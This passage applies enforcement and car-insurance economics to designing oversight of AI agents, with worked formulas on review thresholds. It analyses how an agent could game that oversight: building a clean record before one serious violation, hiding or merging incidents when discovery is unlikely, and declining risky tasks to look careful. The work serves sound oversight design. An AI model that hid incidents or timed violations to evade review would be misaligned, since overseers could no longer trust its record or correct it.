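Within the two violator statuses, enforcement also depended on something close to a decaying penalty score. Blundell and colleagues added up each plant's violations since it last left compliance and reduced the weight of old ones by 10% a quarter. A higher total predicted more inspections, fines and new violations. But a high priority violator had to resolve every outstanding violation, not just wait, to clear its status, which gave it a reason to fix the cause of its violations as well as avoid new ones.

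The data covered 107,705 plants, which were in compliance 95.6% of the time. Because the data could not show directly what would happen without escalating penalties, Blundell and colleagues built a model of the plants' decisions. In the model, a plant that is out of compliance decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control, weighing the cost against the inspections, violations, fines and change of status it can expect if it does nothing.

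They first estimated from the data how regulators treat plants in each situation. They then solved the plant's decision problem for 10,001 combinations of costs and looked for the mix of plant types that best matched how often real plants were in each situation and how often they invested. For the most common type, about 44% of plants, an investment was as much of a burden as a $450,000 fine, and an inspection as much as a $37,400 fine.

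In one simulation with the model, regular and high priority violators paid the same fines, high priority status carried no other burden, and total fines stayed the same. Average pollution damage rose by 164%, from $1.53 million to $4.04 million per plant each quarter, and the share of plants with high priority status rose from 1.4% to 30.8%. In another simulation, keeping damage at its original level without escalating fines required average fines to rise by 519%, from $320 to $1,980 a quarter.

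The gain comes from reserving heavy fines for plants that fail to fix their problems. Raising those fines further would do much less. Doubling them for high-priority violators cut pollution damage by only 3.3%.

The 164% figure is quite uncertain and depends heavily on differences between plants. When Blundell and colleagues assumed that all plants had the same costs, removing escalation raised damage by only about 21%. They also kept the inspection rates for each status unchanged in their simulations, because they could not tell how a different inspection policy would affect what regulators find. The study therefore strongly supports penalties that grow with the record, but offers weaker support for rules that change only the review rate.

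A change in Florida gives more direct evidence of deterrence. In 2012, an EPA review found that the state's penalties for high priority violations were too low. Florida raised them, while enforcement for other plants barely changed. Blundell compared Florida's plants with plants in nearby states and found that compliance improved across Florida, including at plants without high priority status. Emissions fell by roughly 31%. Plants with violations but not yet priority status were among those that improved most, as one would expect if they wanted to avoid the harsher status.

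The EPA also kept a monthly watch list of high-priority violators that had not resolved their violations promptly. Evans (2016), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List*, estimated that being listed lowered a plant's chance of a violation by 10 to 15 percentage points. Publishing the list, which began in late 2011, lowered it by 15 to 23 points. Publication exposed plants to scrutiny from local politicians and campaigners as well as regulators, so the second estimate partly reflects concern for reputation. An internal record of an AI agent's flags would not have this reputational effect unless customers or the public could see it.

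### What the threat depends on

These results depend on the watched party caring about the future. In Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, firms likewise cooperate with regulators only if they care enough about later encounters to give up short-term gains from evasion. In the worked example, the firm complies in the strict group only if next period's costs matter to it at least 49% as much as this period's. With the low chance of release, it does not comply there however patient it is. An agent that is about to be replaced has little to lose from a bad record, unless its operator or its successor inherits the consequences.

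The party must also dislike the strict level of scrutiny. In the estimates by Blundell and colleagues, about 30% of plants seemed to benefit from inspections, so a rule that only sent more inspectors would not have deterred them. The system could still influence these plants because they were especially averse to high priority status and found investment relatively cheap. Similarly, more review alone would not deter an AI agent that is indifferent to it.

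Finally, violations have to be recorded. Harrington's model assumes that an inspection always reveals whether the firm is complying. Suppose instead that a firm can pass off some of its violations as compliance during an inspection, at no cost. In the worked example, the firm stops complying in the strict group once it can fool the inspector a little more than a quarter of the time. A firm that hides a violation avoids the fine and may also be released from the strict group.

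The air-pollution studies rely partly on what plants report about themselves. Blundell and colleagues treat these reports as accurate because deliberately deceiving regulators carries a far greater penalty than an emissions violation. This assumption is reasonable for large plants that face criminal penalties, but applying it to other settings requires evidence.

False positives limit how harsh the strict level can be. Cason and Gangadharan describe a version by the economist Joseph Greenberg with a third group, for habitual offenders, that no firm can leave. The threat of permanent scrutiny can cut violations sharply. But if inspectors sometimes mistake compliance for a violation, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the regulator must inspect all of them every period.

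### The patient agent

The main objection to history-dependent oversight is that an agent could avoid small violations for months to earn light review, then do serious harm. Under the rule in the opening example, waiting for the light level cuts the chance that someone reads a particular harmful action from 50% to 5%.

The threat of future scrutiny normally deters an agent more if the agent is patient. But a patient agent is also more willing to give up small gains now for a large gain from a later violation. If that violation is valuable enough, or ends the agent's deployment anyway, a few weeks of extra review will not deter it. Reviewers also can't predict the violation from the agent's record, which until then looks just like that of a careful agent.

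Harrington's model has a mild form of this problem, since firms with intermediate costs violate whenever they are in the light group. But each violation there does limited harm, and the regulator gets another chance to respond. The objection is much stronger for an agent that could steal credentials or destroy data in a single step. If an agent's possible violations are small and reversible, the savings from lighter review may well be worth the risk.

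Shimshack and Ward (2018) also provide evidence against going too easy on firms with good records. They studied enforcement of the Clean Water Act and found that an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators. The difference arose because these firms seldom violate, so a regulator can threaten them credibly without often having to carry out the threat, not because they were more sensitive to punishment. The study concerns sanctions after a violation rather than inspections, but the same reasoning suggests that an overseer should respond firmly when it catches an agent with a clean record committing a violation.

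### A floor of random inspection

One reply to the objection is to set a minimum rate of random inspection that no record can lower, and to give agents with recent flags extra review on top of it. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) gives a theoretical reason for doing this.

In the model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes over time. Effort makes high quality more likely, but outsiders learn the quality only through inspections. The firm earns more when its reputation is better. The regulator wants to inspect as little as possible while always giving the firm a reason to make an effort.

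If inspections serve only to provide this incentive, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random at a constant rate m:

m = (r + λ) × q / (1 − q), where q = k × (r + λ) / λ

Here r is the rate at which the firm discounts the future, λ is how quickly quality changes, and k is the cost of effort. If r is 0.1 a year, λ is 0.9 and k is 0.45, then q is 0.5 and m is 1. The regulator should inspect once a year on average, with the same chance of inspection each day.

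Inspections on a fixed schedule would have to come about every 8.3 months to be as effective as random ones, which means 44% more inspections. Just after a scheduled inspection, the firm knows the next one is far away, so the interval must be short enough to motivate it even then. As the next date approaches, the incentive becomes stronger than necessary, whereas random inspections keep it constant.

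The rate is also the same after a good result as after a bad one, because in the model effort costs the firm the same and improves its prospects by the same amount whether its quality is high or low. As far as the firm's incentives are concerned, the regulator therefore has no reason to lower the rate after a good result.

In Varas and colleagues' model, past results can matter when the regulator also values the information itself, for example to steer children toward better schools. The best policy can then include a period without inspections after each inspection, and the length of that period can depend on the last result. The firm in their model cares about its reputation rather than about fines or the burden of inspections. They expect that adding punishments based on the record would strengthen the case for scheduled inspections. Their result supports random checks as a way to maintain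 effort with few inspections, but it does not show how an overseer should combine them with a penalty score.

*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) models a regulator that moves firms into the strict group at random and releases them only after an inspection finds them in compliance. This takes fewer inspections than Harrington's scheme. An overseer could similarly keep checking agents with clean records by picking some at random for an occasional week of heavy review. If the agents behaved the same way during those weeks as they do under light review, the results would also help the overseer estimate how many incidents light review misses.

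Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, finds that when an employer wants continuous effort, the best checks come at random and become less frequent but more precise over time. A bad result leads to immediate dismissal. A possible compromise for AI agents with long clean records is to review them less often but more thoroughly.

Random inspection works only if the agent can't predict it. Makofske (2020) warns in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* that firms may comply only when they think an inspection is likely. An overseer should therefore choose at random which actions to review and avoid giving the agent clues about the choice. If the agent can tell that nobody will check certain actions, the minimum inspection rate for those actions is effectively zero.

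Even a truly random floor on review catches repeated violations more reliably than single ones. Suppose a reviewer reads 5% of actions and always recognizes a violation. The chance of catching at least one violation is 5% if the agent commits one, 51% if it commits 14, and 90% if it commits 45. A patient agent that needs only one violation would usually go undetected. The overseer would therefore have to check every action that could cause severe and irreversible harm before it takes effect, however clean the agent's record.

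## When hiding an incident pays

The penalties that deter incidents can also make it worthwhile to hide them. Car insurers have dealt with this problem for decades, and actuaries have worked out when a driver saves money by paying for an accident privately. Much of their calculation applies to AI agents, but the part that makes drivers report serious accidents does not.

### Hunger for bonus

*Hunger for bonus* is the actuaries' term for the habit of absorbing small losses to protect a discount. The Swedish actuary Carl Philipson used the phrase in 1960 in *The Swedish Systems of Bonus*, and the obituary *In Memoriam Carl Philipson* credits him with coining it. *True claim amount and frequency distributions within a bonus-malus system* (Walhin and Paris, 2000) instead credits the phrase to the Belgian actuary Jean Lemaire, who wrote about it in 1977.

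Philipson observed that every bonus system contains a hidden deductible. An insurance contract normally fixes the deductible, which is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays. Under a bonus system, drivers in effect choose their own by deciding which losses are too small to claim for. After Sweden raised its rates and changed its discounts in 1952, claims below 1,000 kronor fell by about half, but the total cost of claims fell by only about 5%.

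In *Optimal Loss Financing under Bonus-Malus Contracts*, Holtan (2001) compares a claim to a loan. The insurer pays for the damage now, and the driver repays it through higher premiums. Suppose a claim raises the annual premium by $500 at first, and this surcharge shrinks by 13% a year. A driver who claims $500 is then borrowing at an interest rate of about 86%. A driver who claims $5,000 will never repay the full amount, so claiming saves money.

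### The reporting threshold

A driver who reports a loss pays higher premiums later, and the increase usually depends on the number of claims, not their size. A driver who keeps quiet pays for the damage, so keeping quiet costs more as the loss grows. The *reporting threshold* is the size of loss at which the two choices cost the same, and below it the driver does better to keep quiet. Dellaert, Frenk and colleagues proved in *Optimal claim behaviour for third-party liability insurances* (1990) that reporting only losses above such a threshold minimizes a driver's expected costs when the policy covers the whole loss.

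Let x be the loss and D the threshold. The driver should keep quiet if:

x < D, where D = δ × (V after reporting − V after silence)

V is the driver's expected total cost from next year onward, and δ is the value today of one euro paid next year. The threshold is therefore the discounted difference in future cost between reporting and not reporting.

In the two-level insurance scheme described at the start, a claim raises next year's premium from 500 to 700 euros and does not affect later premiums. If δ is 0.97, the threshold is 0.97 × 200 = 194 euros for drivers on either level.

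Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Underreporting and Competitive Equilibrium*, prove a more general result for a market with two competing insurers. Drivers can switch between companies, and both companies charge κ times as much on the bad level as on the good one. The threshold is:

D = δ × (κ − 1) × average premium on the good level

The average weights each company's premium by the chance that the driver chooses it. If the companies charge the same premiums, the formula reduces to the discounted gap between the two levels. In the example, κ is 1.4, and 0.97 × 0.4 × 500 again gives 194 euros.

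This threshold can be quite low compared with the cost of a typical accident. In Liang and colleagues' main numerical example, the bad level costs 25% more and the average accident costs about 141. The formula gives a threshold of about 8.6, so drivers would hide only about 4% of accidents.

Schemes with more levels are harder to solve because the driver's future costs depend on which future losses the driver will report, and those decisions depend on future costs. In *La soif du bonus* (1977), Lemaire first calculated the expected cost of being at each level if the driver reports every loss. Those costs give a first set of thresholds, which are used to calculate new costs and then new thresholds, until the numbers stop changing.

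### How a longer memory changes the threshold

Suppose an overseer places an agent under heavy review for N weeks after a flag, and a new flag restarts the count. Each week of heavy review takes g extra hours of the operator's staff time. In the opening example of a coding agent, heavy review took three extra hours a week, so g is 3 if the operator's own staff do the reviewing. Assume for now that the operator can repair the damage quietly, using some staff time, and that nobody finds out.

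To find the threshold, compare two copies of an agent with a clean record. Both have an incident today, but only one gets a flag. The flagged copy costs g more next week. It also costs g more in the week after that, unless a new flag arrives for both copies in the meantime, which would put them in the same position. If p is the weekly chance of no flag, the gap survives into week k with probability p^(k−1). With a weekly discount factor d, the threshold is:

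D = dg + d²gp + d³gp² + … + d^N g p^(N−1)

D = d × g × (1 − (dp)^N) / (1 − dp)

The table uses g = 3 and d = 0.97. A 3% weekly discount would be very steep for money alone, but it could reflect a 3% chance each week that the operator retires the agent. The careful agent gets a flag in 5% of weeks and the careless one in 20%, as in the earlier examples.

| Length of heavy review | Threshold for careful agent (hours) | Threshold for careless agent (hours) |
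|---|---:|---:|
| 1 week | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 4 weeks | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| 12 weeks | 23.2 | 12.4 |

The careful agent's operator would spend up to about ten hours on a quiet repair to avoid a flag with a four-week memory, and up to 23 hours with a 12-week memory. The careless agent's operator gains less from avoiding a flag, because another will probably arrive before the 12 weeks are over.

The formula holds p fixed, although hiding incidents raises it. An agent that hides successfully gets fewer flags, so its clean record lasts longer and becomes more valuable. This feedback can raise the threshold to at most 11.1 hours for the four-week memory and 29.7 hours for the 12-week one, the values it would have if the agent never expected another flag.

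A decaying penalty score has a similar effect. Suppose each flag adds one point, the score is multiplied by a every week, and each point costs the operator three hours of review a week. A flag then costs 3d in the first week, 3d²a in the second and so on, which adds up to:

D = 3d / (1 − da)

The reporting threshold is 5.7 hours when a is 0.5 and 22.9 hours when a is 0.9. The longer memory thus raises the threshold about fourfold, though in the earlier comparison it cut the error in predicting an agent's flag rate by 49%, compared with 13% for the shorter memory.

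Holtan gives a continuous version of this calculation. If a claim adds a surcharge of m to the annual premium, the surcharge shrinks to k times its size each year, and the interest rate is i, then the threshold is m / (i − ln k). With m = $300 and i = 5%, slowing the shrinkage from 13% to 5% a year raises the threshold from about $1,590 to $2,960. Holtan leaves out future claims, but this makes no difference in this example because a later claim adds its own surcharge without changing the cost of the first one.

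An overseer can lengthen the memory without raising the threshold by requiring less review per point. If each point required 0.6 hours of review instead of three, a flag would add six hours in total with a = 0.9, the same as with a = 0.5 and three hours a point. The threshold would be 4.6 hours, slightly below the 5.7 hours for the short memory, because more of the review would come later. The score would predict incidents just as well, since its accuracy does not depend on how much review each point requires.

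Reducing the penalty for a flag makes hiding an incident less attractive, but it also weakens the incentive to prevent one, because the operator avoids the same discounted penalty either way. Longer memory makes hiding more attractive if the overseer keeps the weekly penalty the same, as an overseer who wants more deterrence might do. An overseer who only wants to predict incidents can avoid much of the problem by keeping a long record with mild consequences.

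### Who has the most to lose from a flag

Under the four-week rule, the threshold depends on how much heavy review the agent already faces. If the agent was flagged last week, it has three weeks of heavy review left. A new flag would add only one more week, so hiding the incident avoids much less review than it would for an agent with no recent flags.

| Weeks of heavy review left | Threshold for careful agent (hours) |
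|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 7.4 |
| 0 (clean record) | 10.3 |

A second incident in the same week as a flag has a threshold of zero, because reporting it would not lengthen the review. An agent therefore has the most reason to hide an incident when its record is cleanest. Philipson expected the same of drivers who had already earned several years of discount.

An old Spanish insurance scheme shows the same pattern. Charpentier, David and Elie (2017), in *Optimal Claiming Strategies in Bonus Malus Systems and Implied Markov Chains*, use it to study how hiding changes the distribution of drivers across levels. The scheme has five classes. A clean year moves a driver one class toward the best, and any claim sends the driver to the worst. If p is now the chance of a year without an accident and drivers report everything, the chances of moving between classes are:

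| From class | To 1 (best) | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 (worst) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
| 2 | p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
| 3 | 0 | p | 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | p | 0 | 1 − p |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p | 1 − p |

In the long run, the share of drivers in class 5 is 1 − p, the probability of a claim in the past year. Drivers with a claim followed by one clean year are in class 4, a share of p(1 − p). The shares for classes 3 and 2 are p²(1 − p) and p³(1 − p). Drivers with at least four clean years in a row are in class 1, a share of p⁴.

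If drivers hide small losses, the smaller chance of having an accident and reporting it replaces 1 − p in each row of the table. The next table uses an accident chance of 7.7% a year and an average accident cost of 993. The thresholds come from the paper's expected costs at a 5% discount rate, and the last column from its long-run shares at 2%.

| Class | Premium | Reporting threshold | Share of drivers if they report everything | Share if they hide small losses |
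|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (best) | 70 | 83 | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 80 | 83 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 90 | 73 | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 100 | 54 | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| 5 (worst) | 100 | 26 | 7.7% | 7.1% |

Each threshold is the expected cost of being in the worst class minus the expected cost of being in the class the driver would reach by hiding the loss. For a driver in the best class, this is 1,553 − 1,470 = 83. For a driver in the worst class, who would move up only to class 4, it is 1,553 − 1,527 = 26. The thresholds include no discount factor because, in the model, drivers pay for hidden losses at the end of the year, when the next premium is due.

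The paper lists these thresholds in the opposite order from the premiums beside them, so they seem highest in the worst class. The table above puts them in the reverse order, which agrees with the paper's revised transition matrix, where drivers in the best classes report accidents least often.

The printed thresholds also seem slightly too high. At a 2% discount rate, the paper gives a threshold of 97 for the best class. But a claim can add at most 30 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 90 to the premiums of a driver in that class, so a driver who paid 97 to avoid it would lose money. Solving the paper's equations again at 5% gives thresholds of about 79, 79, 69, 50 and 23 from best to worst. This correction barely changes the long-run shares.

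Hiding small losses only slightly reduces what the Spanish insurer collects. Charpentier and colleagues report an average premium of 76.1 if drivers report everything and 75.8 if they hide small losses. They appear to have used an accident chance of 7.4% for the first figure and 7.7% for the second. If both figures use 7.7%, hiding lowers the average from 76.4 to about 75.9.

### Why the cleanest drivers do not always hide most

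Belgium's scheme in the 1970s had the opposite pattern. Drivers moved down one level after a year without claims. They moved up two levels for the first claim in a year and three for each further claim. Premiums ran from 60% of the base rate at level 1 to 200% at level 18. Lemaire calculated the thresholds for a typical private driver who averaged 0.21 accidents a year and had a base premium of 10,000 francs.

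Drivers at the best level had the lowest threshold, 2,511 francs. They could not earn a further discount, and a claim moved them up only two levels, each of which added 5% of the base rate. New private drivers, who started at level 6, had a threshold of 8,915 francs.

The highest threshold, 26,238 francs, applied to drivers at level 16 who had already gone two years without a claim. Under a special rule, four claim-free years in a row brought any driver above level 10 straight back to level 10. A claim would have raised these drivers' premiums and reset their count of claim-free years. They would have been better off paying for an accident themselves even if it cost nearly twice their annual premium.

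An agent's motive to hide an incident depends on how much it would lose by being flagged, which varies with its position on the scale. If every flagged agent is sent to the strictest level, as in Spain, clean agents have the most to lose. If the rule gives a large reward for completing a clean period, agents that have nearly completed one have the most to lose. To decide where to look for hidden incidents, an overseer could calculate the threshold for every state of the rule and compare them.

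The Belgian results also show that hiding can be common even if most of the harm is still recorded. If drivers followed the best strategy, they would hide about 41% of accidents, and average claims per driver would fall from 0.21 to 0.12 a year. Drivers would spend 72% of their time at the best level, up from 46%. Their average premium would fall from 7,025 to 6,293 francs, while they would pay only 135 francs a year for hidden damage. More than half of the accidents in Lemaire's data cost less than 5,000 francs, but a few very expensive ones raised the average to 17,337 francs.

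In the Spanish example, drivers in the best class hide only about 8% of accidents, because fewer accidents in that model are very small relative to the threshold. For an AI agent, the number of hidden incidents would likewise depend on both how high the threshold is and how many incidents fall below it. If an agent has many trivial incidents, a large share of its incidents could go unrecorded even if the penalty for each flag is modest.

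These figures describe drivers who calculate perfectly. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers may report accidents for ethical reasons and usually don't know their own accident rate. Their model also allows only one accident a year. The model is therefore a benchmark for the incentive to hide accidents, and measuring actual underreporting requires other evidence.

### Clean periods and the end of the contract

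A flag matters less if the agent will soon be retired. In the model used by Dellaert and colleagues, drivers file every claim in the last year of their insurance, because there is no later premium to protect. Likewise, if an operator plans to retire an agent in four weeks, a 12-week penalty has the same effect as a four-week one. The careful agent's threshold falls from 23.2 hours to 10.3 with four weeks left, and to 2.9 with one week left.

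*To report or not to report* (Enzi and Thonhauser, 2026) studies this problem in continuous time. Its contract has a cheap class and an expensive one. A reported claim moves the driver to the expensive class immediately. The driver returns to the cheap class after a full clean period, which restarts with each reported claim. The driver is risk-averse and tries to maximize the expected utility of wealth at the end of the contract.

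The model has no simple formula for the threshold, so it was calculated numerically. In the example, the contract lasts five years, the clean period is two years, and a driver has one accident a year on average, with an average cost of 1. The premium is 1.1 a year in the expensive class. In the cheap class, it starts at 1 and falls the longer the driver stays there.

For drivers in the cheap class, the threshold for reporting a loss falls as the end of the contract approaches, though they still don't report very small losses. For drivers in the expensive class, the threshold depends on how long they have gone without a reported claim and how much time is left in the contract. Early in the contract, a driver who has gone 1.6 years without a reported claim needs only 0.4 more to reach the cheap class and will have plenty of time to benefit from it, so that driver reports only losses above 0.15.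 Near the end, drivers in the expensive class report more, because they can no longer complete the clean period or would gain too little from doing so.

A rise in self-reports shortly before an agent's retirement may mean that the agent is having more incidents, that it has less reason to hide them, or both. Its reason to hide them would not weaken if a successor inherited the record, because a flag would still hurt the operator after the retirement.

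### Where the insurance analogy fails

A driver who doesn't report an accident has to pay for the damage. Under liability insurance, as Walhin and Paris explain, the damage is the other person's losses. The driver pays more when the loss is larger, so drivers hide scratches and report serious crashes, and the accidents missing from an insurer's record are mainly the smallest ones.

Reporting an incident to an overseer does not usually compensate anyone for the harm. If an agent leaks a customer's data or deletes its own operator's files, the customer or operator suffers the loss whether or not the incident is reported. The report only adds a flag to the record. Making the operator bear the harm would encourage care, but would not by itself encourage reporting.

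The other difference is that an overseer may discover an unreported incident through a monitor, the agent's logs or a customer's complaint. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, assume that insurers see only reported losses, since checking every customer would be too expensive.

Both cases fit one inequality. The person or agent choosing whether to report does better to keep quiet if:

B + u × K < D

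D is still the discounted cost of a flag. B is the direct benefit of reporting, u is the *discovery probability*, meaning the chance that a hidden incident later comes to light, and K is the discounted cost if it does. For a driver, B is the insurance payment x and u is zero, so the inequality becomes x < D. For an agent that gains nothing by reporting, B is zero and hiding pays if:

u × K < D

The severity of the incident no longer appears. Suppose that discovery leads to the ordinary flag plus an extra penalty F for having hidden the incident. If discovery comes quickly, K is D + F, and hiding pays if:

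u < D / (D + F)

When F is zero, an agent does better by hiding an incident unless discovery is certain. The simple rule in the opening example has this flaw because it treats a self-report like any other flag. An agent that keeps quiet may avoid the penalty, and at worst it receives the same penalty it would have received for reporting.

The table shows how large F must be to make reporting at least as good as hiding for the careful agent with a clean record.

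| Length of heavy review | 10% chance of discovery | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 week | 26 hours | 2.9 hours | 0.3 hours |
| 4 weeks | 93 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 12 weeks | 209 hours | 23.2 hours | 2.6 hours |

The required penalty rises in proportion to what the agent loses from a flag, so a longer memory needs a harsher response to hidden incidents. A low chance of discovery raises the penalty even more. Delay also raises it, because the agent may no longer be running when the incident is discovered. With a four-week memory and a 10% chance of discovery, the extra penalty needed rises from 93 hours to about 130 if discovery takes ten weeks.

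Severity can still affect the decision indirectly. A deleted production database will probably draw complaints, so u is high. A copied password may leave no visible trace, even though it could eventually do more harm. If agents follow this incentive, the record will omit the incidents that are hardest to discover, some of which may be serious. An overseer therefore can't assume that the worst cases are in the record, as a car insurer reasonably can.

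Giving serious incidents more penalty points can give agents more reason to hide them than trivial ones, unless the penalty for hiding rises too. Under the four-week rule, with the penalty for hiding (F) fixed at 93 hours, an agent benefits from hiding an ordinary flag only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. If a serious incident carries ten times the penalty of an ordinary flag, the agent benefits from hiding it whenever the chance of discovery is below about 53%.

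Reporting could have some direct benefit if the overseer helps limit the damage, for example by cancelling a leaked password before anyone uses it. B would then be positive for an operator that expects to bear some of that damage, and often larger for serious incidents. This would restore part of the incentive that insurance gives drivers. A discount for self-reports would lower D, on the other side of the inequality.

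Lighter review of clean agents also makes hiding harder to deter. Suppose the chance of discovering a hidden incident is 20% under light review and 90% under heavy review, the same detection rates as in the earlier three-level example. Under the four-week rule, an extra penalty of at least 41 hours would be needed to make hiding unprofitable for a careful agent with a clean record. For the same agent one week after a flag, about 15 minutes would be enough. The clean agent has more to lose from a flag and is less likely to be caught hiding an incident, so a penalty that deters recently flagged agents from hiding incidents may be far too small for agents with clean records.

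## Care, avoidance and hiding told apart in car insurance

If an insurer raises the penalty for a claim and claims then fall, drivers may be having fewer accidents or reporting fewer of them. An overseer who lengthens an agent's record and then sees fewer flags faces the same ambiguity. Economists have found several ways to distinguish fewer accidents from less reporting in insurance data.

### Three ways to lower the same count

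Leaving false flags aside, the number of flags an agent receives is:

flags = tasks × incidents per task × share of incidents recorded

Care lowers the number of incidents per task for the same kind of work. Avoidance lowers the number of tasks, or replaces them with tasks less likely to lead to a flag. Hiding lowers the share of incidents recorded.

Suppose an agent does 200 tasks a month, has an incident in 5% of them and gets a flag for each. Any of the three responses could reduce its flags from 10 to 6:

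| | Tasks | Incidents per task | Incidents | Flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 200 | 5% | 10 | 10 |
| Care | 200 | 3% | 6 | 6 |
| Avoidance | 120 | 5% | 6 | 6 |
| Hiding | 200 | 5% | 10 | 6 |

The penalty score falls equally in all three cases. An overseer who also counts tasks can detect avoidance in this example. Care and hiding still look the same unless the overseer learns about incidents from another source.

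Economists draw a slightly different distinction, between two kinds of *moral hazard*, their term for how people change their behavior when someone else bears part of the cost. *Ex ante* moral hazard comes before an accident, when insured drivers take too little care. *Ex post* moral hazard comes afterwards, and in car insurance it concerns the decision whether to claim. They separate the two because preventing an accident saves the cost of the damage, whereas a driver who doesn't claim still has to pay it.

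Care and avoidance both come before the accident, so economists group them together. Their vocabulary can also mislead an overseer. In Li and Zheng (2024), *Experience Rating and Moral Hazard in Insurance Markets*, drivers who stop claiming for small losses show a reduction in ex post moral hazard, which sounds like an improvement, but an overseer would call it hiding.

### Hard cases

A driver who drives half as far will have roughly half as many accidents. The reduction is real, but each kilometer is as dangerous as before, so this is avoidance. Its value depends on what happens to the trips. Dropping unnecessary trips makes the roads safer, and the driver loses little. If the driver's spouse makes the same trips in another car, the accidents count against that car's policy instead. Likewise, an agent that passes all its deployments to a second agent improves its own record without making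 deployments safer.

Declining a risky but useful task is also avoidance. Suppose a task is worth two hours of work to a customer and has a 2% chance of an incident that would do 20 hours' worth of damage. The expected damage is 0.4 hours, so the task is worth doing. The operator, who would not bear the damage, earns the equivalent of 0.3 hours. Under the four-week rule in the previous section, a careful agent's operator loses about 10.3 hours from a flag. The expected loss is 0.21 hours, so the operator accepts the task. With a 12-week memory, the loss from a flag rises to 23.2 hours and the expected loss to 0.46, so the operator turns the task down. A longer memory can therefore encourage avoidance as well as hiding.

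Avoidance of this kind can look like care. Suppose 150 of an agent's 200 tasks are routine, with a 2% incident rate, and the other 50 are difficult, with a 14% rate. If the agent refuses the difficult ones, its average rate falls from 5% to 2%, although it does no task more safely. The overseer therefore has to compare incident rates on similar tasks and keep track of refusals. Some refusals are sensible, and a useful test is whether the agent would have good reason to decline the task even if it didn't risk a flag.

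Fixing damage before anyone looks is harder to classify. If an agent notices a wrong file path before it runs a delete command, no incident has occurred, and the check is care. If it deletes the file, restores it from a backup and reports what happened, it has limited the damage without hiding anything. If it mentions neither the deletion nor the restoration, it has hidden an incident, even if the harm was small. Drivers do something similar when they pay for the other party's repairs themselves, which compensates the victim but keeps the accident off the insurer's record. Vukina and Nestic, in *Do People Drive Safer When Accidents are More Expensive*, expect many minor accidents in Croatia to go unreported because drivers settle them this way.

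Merging two small incidents into one report is partial hiding if the rule counts reports, because only one of the incidents adds to the score. Li, Liu and Peng (2013), in *Expiration Dates in Automobile Insurance Contracts*, found signs of this in Taiwan, where premiums depended on the number of claims and not on their size. Drivers lost only the discount for a clean year when they made their first claim, but each further claim that year added 20% of the basic premium, so they had a reason to save up several scratches and file for them together.

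For the most common comprehensive policy, between 32% and 41% of claims came in the last month of the policy year, compared with about 8% if claims were spread evenly. Drivers who had already claimed that year were less likely to file in the last month, as one would expect if many were saving up losses for a single claim. But some drivers may instead have wanted part of their premium back, and car dealers who sold insurance alongside new cars had an interest in encouraging repairs before the policy ran out. Li and colleagues could not tell how many claims combined several losses. An overseer can remove the temptation to combine incidents by counting the incidents in each report instead of the number of reports.

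### China's reform

In 2015 and 2016, China's insurance regulator made past claims matter more for the price of voluntary car insurance. The discount for drivers with the best records, for example, rose from 30% to 40%, which gave them more to lose. The change officially took effect in 6 provinces and cities in June 2015, in 12 more in January 2016 and in the remaining 18 in July 2016.

Because regions started the reform at different times, Li and Zheng could compare those that had started it with those that had not. A nationwide trend, such as safer cars, would affect both groups, so they attributed the difference in how claims changed to the reform. They used a 5% sample of the country's policies from 2013 to 2017, which contained more than 7 million policies on about 1.7 million vehicles.

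The study compared claims that are hard to hide with claims that are easy to hide. Liability insurance pays for damage to other people. A driver who wants to avoid a liability claim has to agree on a payment with the other party, which takes time and may fail. Collision insurance pays for damage to the driver's own car, so the driver can usually decide alone whether to claim.

Liability insurance in China has a compulsory part and a voluntary part. The reform did not change the penalty for claims on the compulsory part, so it gave drivers no new reason to hide them. If those claims fell, drivers were probably having fewer accidents.

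| Type of claim | Did the reform raise the penalty? | Change in monthly claim rate | Change in average claim size |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Compulsory liability | No | −28% | No significant change |
| Voluntary liability | Yes | −17% | No significant change |
| Collision | Yes | −52% | +26% |

The collision figures cover only drivers who bought collision insurance throughout the period. The reform also changed who bought it, so without this restriction a change in the mix of drivers could have looked like a change in behavior.

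Two patterns suggest that drivers were hiding small losses. The average collision claim grew by about 690 yuan, as it would if the cheapest claims disappeared. The monthly claim rate also fell by at least 0.5 per 100 policies among the cheapest quarter of collision claims, but by no more than 0.4 among the most expensive quarter. Expensive claims are rarely worth hiding, so the fall among them probably reflects fewer accidents.

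### How much of the fall was hiding

Collision claims fell by 52%, and Li and Zheng attribute about 46% of that fall to drivers not claiming. They assume that the reform reduced the accidents behind collision claims by 28%, the same as for the accidents behind compulsory liability claims. That leaves 24 of the 52 percentage points, or about 46%, for accidents that drivers didn't claim for.

The result depends heavily on this assumption. Collision insurance also covers accidents such as scraping a wall, which may be easier or harder to prevent than crashes with other people. If the accidents it covers fell by only 17%, as voluntary liability claims did, then by the same calculation 67% of the fall in claims would be due to drivers not claiming. If they fell by 40%, the share would be 23%.

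Subtracting percentages is also only approximate when the changes are this large. Suppose drivers would have claimed for 100 accidents before the reform. If accidents fall by 28%, 72 remain, but drivers claim for only 48, so they no longer report a third of the accidents they would once have reported. On a logarithmic scale, which suits reductions that multiply, not claiming accounts for 55% of the fall in claims. Roughly half is a reasonable estimate, with a wide margin on either side.

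The comparison does not separate care from avoidance. Li and Zheng describe the fall in liability claims as a reduction in risky driving, but they measured claims per policy, not per kilometer. Claims per policy would also have fallen if drivers had left the car at home more often.

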